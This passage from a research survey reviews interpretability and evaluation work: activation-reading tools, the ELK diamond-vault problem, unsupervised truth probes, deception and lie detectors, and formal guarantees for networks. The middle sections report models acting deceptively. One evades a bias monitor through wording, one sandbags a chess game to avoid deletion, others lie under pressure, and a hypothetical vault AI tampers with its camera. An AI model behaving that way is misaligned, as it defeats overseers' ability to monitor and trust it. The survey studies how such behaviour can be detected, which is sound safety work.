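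The tools did change some predictions. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The code was an artefact of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a compiled program. The predictor first thought the surrounding decompiler output had caused the mistake. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned optimisation throughout and never the decompiler, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor raised its estimate that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding output from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did make it.

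In another case, Gemma was using a tool for the video-streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor's explanation was that Gemma had chosen a celebrity, and its estimate that changing the default would matter fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Changing the default did eliminate the behaviour.

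More generally, the tools made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

### What the null result can show

The tools could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow the predictor to edit prompts, steer the model or patch its activations, because it could then have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The rule was reasonable, but it excluded the methods that give the best evidence about causes. Activations can contain information that a network never uses, so it isn't very surprising that descriptions of activations on one prompt were poor guides to what would happen on another.

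The conversation itself also contained a good deal of information. A score of 0.81 leaves room for improvement, but nobody knows how much a perfect reading tool could improve it, since some results may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The test also includes only behaviours whose causes an experimenter can change by editing the prompt. Activation-reading tools might still help with things that leave no sign in the text, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that a conversation is a test. The null result is a reason to doubt that they would, although the experiment did not test such cases directly.

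A related experiment suggests that predictors can improve without looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tens of thousands of claims about its own behaviour. It became much better at predicting the effects of edits, scoring within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8. But a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen did equally well. The training therefore seems to have taught general patterns in Qwen's behaviour that an outsider could also learn, and there was no sign that Qwen could draw on its own internal state.

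Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with auditing games, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. They attribute the difference mainly to narrow training, which produces content that is absent from the prompt. For example, some model organisms have learned to keep a secret word. An investigator can find it by looking for concepts that are active just before the model answers but appear nowhere in the conversation. This strategy could not reveal why Gemma misread the function, because the cause was the words "max" and "min", which were in the prompt.

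The traces that Minder and colleagues found support this explanation. But the contrast is less sharp than Karvonen and colleagues suggest, because activation-reading tools also had mixed results in AuditBench, where the behaviours were planted. They helped most on the models trained with synthetic documents and SFT, but on the KTO models they were on average worse than chat alone. SAEs gave little overall benefit.

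An auditing game also requires the investigator to think of a hypothesis about the whole model, while CHIVE supplies a hypothesis and the investigator judges whether it is right. Some researchers think interpretability tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, so testing whether the tools can confirm one might miss their value. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

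This weakens the claim that the tool was needed in those cases, but there were only four, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, so their wording may have hinted at the causes. A tool could also still be useful for noticing an odd behaviour among thousands of conversations, and neither the guesses nor the CHIVE claims are a test of that.

Activations alone may not contain the causal relationship, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or circuits to find it. Or the activations may contain it, but current tools fail to extract it. Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve the existing tools' results, including by having a language model optimise the prompts and settings overnight, but saw no benefit. Training a new tool on CHIVE's data would be a better test of whether the activations contain the relationship.

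Researchers could separate the effect of planting a behaviour from that of the question asked by combining the two designs. For example, they could take the medical models that react to a patient's race and ask predictors whether particular edits to the case description would change the model's answer. If the tools helped on those models but not on Gemma, their success in auditing games would probably be due to the planting. If they helped on neither, even though the same tools could identify the bias in an auditing game, the difference would be due to the question asked.

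## Experiments on belief and deception, where the labels are in doubt

To test a tool that detects a model's beliefs or lies, researchers need examples whose correct labels they already know, and such labels are hard to get. Researchers can run a model to check a prediction about how an edited prompt will change its answer, but they can't check in the same way whether the model believes something or is trying to mislead someone.

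### Two ways to answer a question about hidden facts

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show, and the system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly predict that video correctly without representing the swap or the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

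The owners therefore want to ask whether the diamond is still there. They add a component called a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases people can't understand.

Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *v* the predicted video, *a* the actions and *q* the question. Training could produce either of two reporters:

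direct translator: answer = *T*(*z*, *q*)

human simulator: answer = *H*(*v*, *a*, *q*)

The direct translator, *T*, converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, *T* finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator, *H*, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. In the training cases people reach the right conclusion, so *T* and *H* give the same answers and the training data can't distinguish them. If a perfect fake has replaced the diamond on the pedestal, *T* answers that the diamond is gone, while *H* answers that it is still there.

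Labelling mistakes make things worse. If the human labellers get 1% of the training cases wrong, *H* matches every label and *T* matches only 99%, so training favours *H*, the reporter that copies human errors.

Christiano and colleagues look for remedies with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. The builder might propose that a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer and then supply the true labels. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and misses it. A reporter that imitates the observer therefore gets some training cases wrong. A more thorough reporter that checks all 100 flaws gets those cases right, but it still relies on human concepts, so it would miss an attack based on physics that no person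 understands.

The builder could also penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. The breaker answers that the dictionary grows with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the translator is more complicated. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising long computations, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that this would work with a clever choice of training data.

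They reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail, because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI systems become. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is.

### Restricting the questions to ones with clear answers

The predictor may also represent the world in ways that don't match human concepts, which Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch. If nothing in the predictor stands for "diamond", it may be unclear what would count as a truthful answer about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore count only unambiguous failures, in which the system gives a plainly wrong answer to a question that people understand.

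One of their examples is an AI system that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. Someone asks it whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the system should answer yes, because in human terms, being the same chair explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05. If someone secretly swapped it for an identical chair, the answer "it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it" would be plainly wrong. That answer would also be wrong if someone had replaced the chair piece by piece during the minute, even though people may disagree about whether the result is "the same chair". The chair would look the same only because someone chose matching pieces, and the answer leaves this out.

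A harder example involves people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and who question a system that represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the system should ideally answer that miasma was present, because such clusters have a real cause, which these people call "miasma". If someone had poisoned the guests, it should answer that miasma was not the cause. But in many other cases the theory of miasma is too crude to determine the right answer, so Christiano and colleagues would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing counterexample.

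Restricting the questions to the outside world is a sensible response to non-human structure, because people can then judge an answer without understanding the predictor's variables. But it excludes much of what an auditor may want to know. Christiano and colleagues point out that their questions don't cover what an AI system is trying to do or whether it is lying. A reporter that passed their test could reveal that the diamond was gone, but not whether the system meant to deceive anyone.

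### Testing whether honesty generalises

Earlier in 2021, Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* had proposed a way to study the problem with existing models. Researchers would take a language model that has learned from English and French text but has seen few translations, and train it to answer questions in English about the grammar and vocabulary of French sentences. They would then ask it about tone, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad, and bilingual speakers would mark the answers. The model uses tone to predict French text, so a wrong answer would suggest that it has some relevant knowledge but doesn't report it.

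The proposal deliberately uses only three to five categories of question. In the situation Christiano worries about, people can train a system on a few kinds of question they can check, but must then trust it on a kind they can never check.

Christiano expected this basic version to fail and suggested also training the model to give plausible answers about tone. People who know no French can still reject an answer that merely defines a word, or one that clashes with the literal meaning of the sentence. Models that pass these checks would give either true answers or convincing made-up ones, and giving true answers might be easier to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

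In the discussion that followed, one critic put the chance of a negative result above 80%, arguing that training for plausibility tends to produce plausible answers that are often wrong. A model could also be partly honest, giving false answers a tenth or a third of the time and still passing every check. Christiano replied that each further check rules out more ways of being wrong, and that a model can hardly pass them all without understanding what people mean by the words.

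Another commenter thought the result might be impossible to interpret, because training on correct answers about tone also teaches the model more about tone. Suppose a model trained that way gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and a model trained only for plausibility does so 17% of the time. The gap could come from dishonesty in the second model or extra knowledge in the first. Christiano also worried that honesty might generalise for French but not for subjects that no person understands, because honest explanations of French are common in a model's training text and convincing nonsense about it is rare. He suggested a stricter test using a game-playing system trained without human commentary.

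### Searching for truth by consistency

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to find out what a model takes to be true without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a claim and its denial can't both be true. For each claim, the researchers give the model the question "Is this claim true?" once with "Yes" added and once with "No" added, and record the activations. They subtract the average activation of each group, so that a probe can't simply detect the added word. The probe then turns the two activations into probabilities, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), and training minimises the average over all claims of

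[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that CCS did better on ten datasets than asking the model.

Many properties other than truth satisfy these conditions. Suppose each prompt mentions whether a character called Ben accepts the claim. A probe for agreement with Ben outputs 1 for the answer that matches his opinion and 0 for the other, so its loss is zero. Any division of the claims into two groups allows a loss of zero, if the probe outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" in one group and the reverse in the other. A linear probe with enough dimensions can fit such a division, just as it can fit random labels. As with the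 dogs and their collars, testing on new claims would not expose a probe for Ben's opinion if the new prompts mention his opinion too. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS can pick up a character's opinion, or irrelevant words added to the text, instead of truth.

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on two Llama 3.1 models. Besides CCS, they used prompts whose example answers came from the model, and probes trained on an easy task with known answers, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. In one set of tests, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem, and they added a distracting feature to one solution at random.

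| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with one of the two solutions | The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy |
| One solution is in a different tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| The prompt asks whether political statements are factually correct | The output of nearly all methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy |

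The methods seem to find whatever property stands out most in the activations, and in the political statements that was not truth.

They also did poorly when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they might be for an auditor looking for rare misconduct. Canavan and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a positive example above a negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only the probe trained on the easy task exceeded 0.75 at telling safe commands from malicious ones. It reached 0.87 in the larger model but only 0.67 in the smaller one.

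The methods were also overconfident about questions without a factual answer. When tested on a mix of maths solutions and political value judgements, some methods ranked the maths solutions well but gave the value judgements almost equally extreme scores. Combining several probes, or combining CCS with training on easy examples, helped in some tests but not reliably.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these datasets are artificial, and they did not test methods that retrain the whole model. Their tests were generous to unsupervised probes, because they used the true labels to decide which end of a probe meant "true". People who use such a probe on questions they can't answer themselves won't have those labels, and they may not notice that it has found something other than truth.

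### Why labels of strategic deception are hard to trust

A deception detector needs examples labeled for deception, not just for falsehood. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another entity to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers have too few examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so nobody can yet show that a detector works on the most dangerous cases.

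Many apparent examples of deception could be reflexes. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably has a conditioned response and isn't trying to influence what Alice believes. Smith and colleagues find it harder to classify a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been hiding information deliberately, or it might just have picked up a habit of harsh wording.

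Experiments can help to show whether apparent deception relies on understanding what others believe or only on a learned association. A dog that wants to go out and play may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet. It may understand that its owner will believe this, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the learned association becomes the more likely explanation. Researchers can similarly change what a model is told about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

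Role-play creates a different doubt, because an actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience. Smith and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Most of the models they tested rated prompts of this kind as much less realistic than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written these role-play prompts, Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher. Asking about realism may itself make a model more likely to give such answers, so they don't prove that Gemini was treating the scene as fiction when it reassured the President.

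In another test, a user demanded a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question and claimed that the right answer would help him make a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so on purpose. The model seems to have compromised between refusing and following the format instruction. It probably wasn't trying to make the user believe the answer, because it told him the answer was wrong.

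A prompt may also change what a model believes. Researchers commonly ask a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure and label a contradictory answer a lie. This assumes the model's belief has stayed the same. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. The first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false answer was sincere.

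Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour, which is close to dispositionalism. On this approach, an observer can infer what an animal believes from what it does, because its desires for food or safety are fairly easy to guess. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. If the model only chats, its statements are its only actions, so the observer can't catch it saying one thing and doing another.

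Even correct labels might not make deception detectable from activations. A chess program can regularly play a particular kind of attack without an internal variable for it, because it chooses each move through a separate search. Smith and colleagues think this exact mechanism is not very plausible in language models, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause for a probe to find.

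### Lie detectors trained on uncertain labels

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained detectors on lies told under pressure by models that had not been trained to lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in twelve settings. In one, a model acting as a publicist denied a client's criminal conviction. In another, a model chose a weak chess move after reading that playing too well would lead to its deletion, a kind of deliberate underperformance that researchers call sandbagging. In a third, a model picked a wrong answer because it was marked with a star, then justified the choice without mentioning the star.

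Hopkins and colleagues first labelled the examples automatically, for instance by checking whether an answer under pressure contradicted the model's neutral answer. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels, given the correct answers, and about 25% of them changed. The changed labels were concentrated in cases of flattery. A user's hint can make an unsure model change its answer at random, towards or away from the user's opinion, and the automatic labelling counted every random change towards it as flattery.

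The revised labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 10 of 10 examples of flattery, 8 of 10 factual lies and 7 of 10 misleading explanations. Agreement on eight of ten examples is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 44% to 97%. GPT-5 was also instructed not to infer intent, so the labels could not separate strategic deception from other false statements even if every judgement were correct.

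Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, using half of the lie types, and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without this training. Longer training and more varied examples did not close the gap.

This difference in AUROC matters in practice. Suppose the detector's scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, and an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of honest answers raise an alarm. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about half of the lies, while one with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 catches about 6% to 8%.

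Simply asking a large model worked much better. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, while Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the prompt and the type of lie. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?". The scores near 1 may overstate what large models can detect. GPT-5 produced the labels by reading the transcripts, so Qwen may have scored well partly because the two models judge the same text in similar ways. Some settings also included an instruction to lie, which makes the lie obvious to anyone who sees the instruction.

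Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure to generalise. The first is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. If the star determines the choice but the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about this, the model isn't concealing anything, and training can't teach it to report the cause. The advantage of third-person questions fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one that Hopkins and colleagues mention, that a model playing a role avoids breaking character when questioned directly.

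Smith and colleagues offer the other two explanations. Some responses labelled as lies may be reflexes, and a detector trained on them would learn to recognise the reflex. The label changes support this explanation for flattery. Alternatively, the pressure may have changed the model's beliefs, in which case the labels are wrong and the detector learns to recognise a change of context. That would explain why detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

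In each case, a detector could do well on familiar lies by learning the features of a particular setting. The results support this general account. A detector trained on false claims of inability in one task also worked on underperformance at chess, where the model also feigns inability, but detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught sandbagging. The experiment does not show which of the three explanations is right. To test the first, researchers could train a different model of similar ability on the same transcripts, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they trained Llama on claims about Qwen. If both detectors failed on the same new types of lie, a lack of self-knowledge would not be the main problem.

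The design resembles Christiano's proposal, with lie types in place of grammar and tone, and the result counts against the hope that honesty generalises from a few categories. But the French experiment would have had reliable labels. Here, some of the failure on new types could arise because what is labelled a lie differs between settings. Hopkins and colleagues also updated only a small set of added weights and did not test detectors that read activations.

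### Partial remedies

Researchers could try to detect known falsehoods, meaning statements that contradict what the model believes, whether or not it intends to deceive. This removes the need to establish intent, but Smith and colleagues note that role-play and changed beliefs still leave the labels in doubt. Researchers could also use cases where a model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. Those labels are usually clear, but a detector trained on them may learn only to recognise such statements, and would then miss a model that did not write its plan down. Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about models that act as agents, for example by writing and running code, because a model's actions can contradict what it says.

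Some models already give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that Chinese developers trained to censor political subjects. Qwen3 models often make false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answer the same questions correctly. The researchers selected 90 test questions that often led to false answers and compiled over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model's answers. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least 3 of 20 answers and a second model confirmed it.

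Several methods made the Qwen models more truthful, including training them on honest answers about unrelated subjects and having them continue a plain document in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official line and an "Unbiased AI" is about to respond. No method removed all the false answers. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, the censored models did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on unrelated examples of truthfulness were similarly accurate and took less compute to run.

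These probes generalised better than the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained, perhaps because the task was narrower. All the answers were factual statements on subjects the models knew about, and none involved feigned inability or a misleading account of the model's own reasoning.

The labels are also more reliable than most. A model is very unlikely to guess specific, independently confirmed details about an event, so the information must be in its weights. But the "Unbiased AI" is also a role, and someone could argue that the model's beliefs change with the role it plays. The correct answers also don't show why the model gives false ones at other times, since censorship training could have produced a reflex with no aim of misleading the user. Researchers could investigate this by telling the model that the user already knows the facts, as with the sceptical dog owner, and checking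 whether the false answers continue.

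## Proofs, guarantees and networks trained to be easier to read

Experiments test a model only on the inputs someone tries. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including ones no tester would find, so it could in principle support a worst-case claim. But a proof needs a precise statement, and nobody has one for "this model believes it is being watched". Researchers have instead proved statements about a network's accuracy, the stability of its answers, and whether a simplified description of it gives nearly the same results.

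### Compact proofs

The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is on a finite set of inputs is to run it on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the networks on all of them showed an average accuracy of 99.92% and took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network. Adding a fifth number would multiply the operations needed by about 80.

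Each network has one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. The network copies the numbers the head attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

One of the shorter proofs relies on the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. Suppose the input is (10, 20, 50, 30). The proof uses simpler inputs that also end in 30 and have 50 as their largest number, but contain at most one of 10 and 20. If the network answers 50 on all of these, it must also answer 50 on the original input. The proof therefore requires checking only combinations of three numbers, and there are at most 64³ (about 262,000) of them.

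Even shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers. They rely on the head giving more weight to large numbers, so a number far below the largest has little influence. These proofs can therefore assume the worst value for that number without weakening the guarantee much.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
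| Check pairs, with careful worst-case estimates | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| Check pairs, with cruder estimates | 34.9% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

A proof counts an input as an error unless it can show that the answer is right, so the lower figures don't mean that the networks make more mistakes. The cruder estimates are so much lower because they allow the same number to have different values in different parts of the calculation.

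These guarantees cover average accuracy over all inputs. They have no sampling error, but they don't guarantee a correct answer for every input. A guarantee of 95.3% still allows wrong answers on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, because a faithful explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this in several proofs that replace the head's table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks where that pattern was more dominant.

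*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) provides a clearer test, using 100 networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. A proof based on the paper's explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing above 0% for the rest. The researchers examined the rest and found that many departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. A proof based on a different explanation gave no useful bound for any network. A proof can fail because its estimates are too crude, even if the explanation is right, but here the failures led the researchers to real gaps in the explanation.

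### How small unexplained errors add up

Most explanations leave something out, and a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is missing. Suppose an explanation omits 100 small effects, each of which can raise or lower the right answer's score by 0.1, and the right answer normally leads by 3. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1. But a proof that doesn't include information about how they combine must allow for a total of 100 × 0.1 = 10, so it can't rule out a wrong answer. Coordinated attacks on a weighted sum are much stronger than random noise for the same reason.

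Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a network with only one layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, or tables of weights. Approximating the final product by its strongest pattern causes only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

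Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could in principle build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one dictionary for several layers at once. Let ε be the largest possible error at a layer. Then

ε at this layer ≤ *K* × (ε at the previous layer) + new error,

where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102. The paper obtained useful bounds within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model.

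Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron together, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. In a small story-writing model, the penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. This makes the crosscoder easier to reason about, but the whole-model proof is still not feasible.

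### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, has explored replacing the guarantee with a realistic estimate. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a network gives a harmful output only when units A and B are both active. If A is active on 10% of inputs and B on 20%, the default estimate is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. If someone then finds from the weights that A excites B, so that B is active on half the inputs that activate A, the estimate rises to 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%.

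A heuristic argument would treat the 100 small effects in the earlier example as independent. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of 1, and the chance that it overcomes a lead of 3 and makes the answer wrong is about 0.13%. But if every pair of effects has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about 3.3 and the chance rises to about 18%. Overlooking a weak but widespread correlation can therefore make the estimate wrong by a factor of more than 100.

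Such estimates would be most valuable for outputs too rare to appear in testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches on small transformers. One fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or output scores and extrapolates to the rare output. The other, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects the estimate for that search. Both gave better estimates than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling gave the best.

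A proof remains valid after new discoveries, but new evidence can raise or lower a heuristic estimate. Someone could therefore make a dangerous system look safe by reporting only the connections that lower the estimated risk. Independence may also be a poor default assumption for a trained network, because training adjusts all the weights together. Some critics worry that a theory developed before there is evidence from real networks will rest on the wrong assumptions. Researchers working on the theory reply that they use small tasks, such as finding the largest number, to learn what it needs to cover.

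### Certifying an answer by a vote

Randomised smoothing keeps the guarantee but makes a narrower claim, that a classifier's answer stays the same for all inputs close to a given one. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer on a fraction *p* of all possible noisy copies. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that if *p* is above one half, no change to the image with Euclidean length below

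*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a fraction *p* of a bell curve below it. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, this number is about 2.33, so *R* is about 0.58.

The guarantee holds because moving the image slightly changes the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the direction the image moves. If 99% of the copies are on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, so an attacker must move the centre that far before half the copies are on the wrong side.

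The radius is small for a large image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a change of length 0.58 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The user must also estimate *p* by sampling, which limits the radius that can be certified. Even if the network classifies 100,000 noisy copies the same way, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p* but makes the images harder to classify.

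Random noise can support a guarantee against deliberately chosen changes because the guarantee applies to the vote among thousands of noisy copies, not to the original network's answer on a single image. That network can pass a million random tests and still get an adversarial example very close to the original photograph wrong, but one wrong answer barely affects the vote.

A stable answer can be wrong, and it reveals little about how the network reached it. For example, a detector labelled "dog" might actually respond to collars. If an auditor smoothed its output, the result could be certifiably stable on every photograph in the collection, but the label would still be wrong.

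### Circuits and dictionaries with guarantees

A proof can address the interpretation more directly by bounding the difference between a network and a simplified version of it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in small image networks. For every image *z* within a set distance of the chosen images, they require

‖circuit's output on *z* − network's output on *z*‖ ≤ δ,

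where δ is the largest difference they allow. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and use a verifier, a program that computes limits on what a network can output over a whole range of inputs. Their search starts with the full network and removes components one at a time, as long as the verifier can still establish the bound.

They compared the verified search with an ordinary version that checked only sampled images. All the circuits from the verified search stayed within the bound over the whole range. The table gives the share of circuits from the ordinary search that did the same.

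| Images | Ordinary circuits within the bound | Average size, ordinary and verified | Average time, ordinary and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
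| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

The verified circuits needed only slightly more components, but the search took far longer, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. They also obtained guarantees for activation patching. Among circuits found by setting the components outside the circuit to zero or to their average, only 33% to 63% stayed within the bound for all the values those components could take over a range of inputs. The verified method again reached 100%.

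Agreement on every input doesn't identify a single mechanism. Hadad and colleagues illustrate different kinds of minimal circuit with a network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and it always equals *x*₂. One component copies *x*₂, so it forms a faithful circuit on its own. Another faithful circuit combines a component that copies *x*₁ with one that is 1 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ. Together these also give *x*₂ on every input, but neither does so alone. A proof of agreement doesn't distinguish between the two circuits. Preferring the smaller one is a convention, and the full network uses the components of both.

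Verifiers can also be applied to SAEs in language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied SAEs and also transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. They first replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For SAEs, the overlap was equivalent to keeping about 8 or 9 of the 20 in the worst layer of GPT-2 and about 15 in the worst layer of Gemma 2 2B. These figures reflect only the attacks they tried, so a better attack might reduce the overlap further.

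To obtain a guarantee, they defined a region around the activations of the altered sentences and computed an upper limit on the SAE's reconstruction error within it. Retraining an SAE for GPT-2 to lower this limit reduced it by about 90%. But the verifier could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the 20 features that they would remain among the most active.

The small number may partly reflect GPT-2, since a faithful SAE should change when the model does, and GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym swaps. The guarantee also doesn't cover every rewording of a sentence. The verifier can't follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the region separately at each layer from observed activations. An untested combination of synonyms might fall outside it.

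### Adversarial training

Researchers can also change the network so that it is easier to interpret. Adversarial training chooses the weights *w* to minimise

average over examples of [max over δ of loss(*w*, *x* + δ, *y*)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

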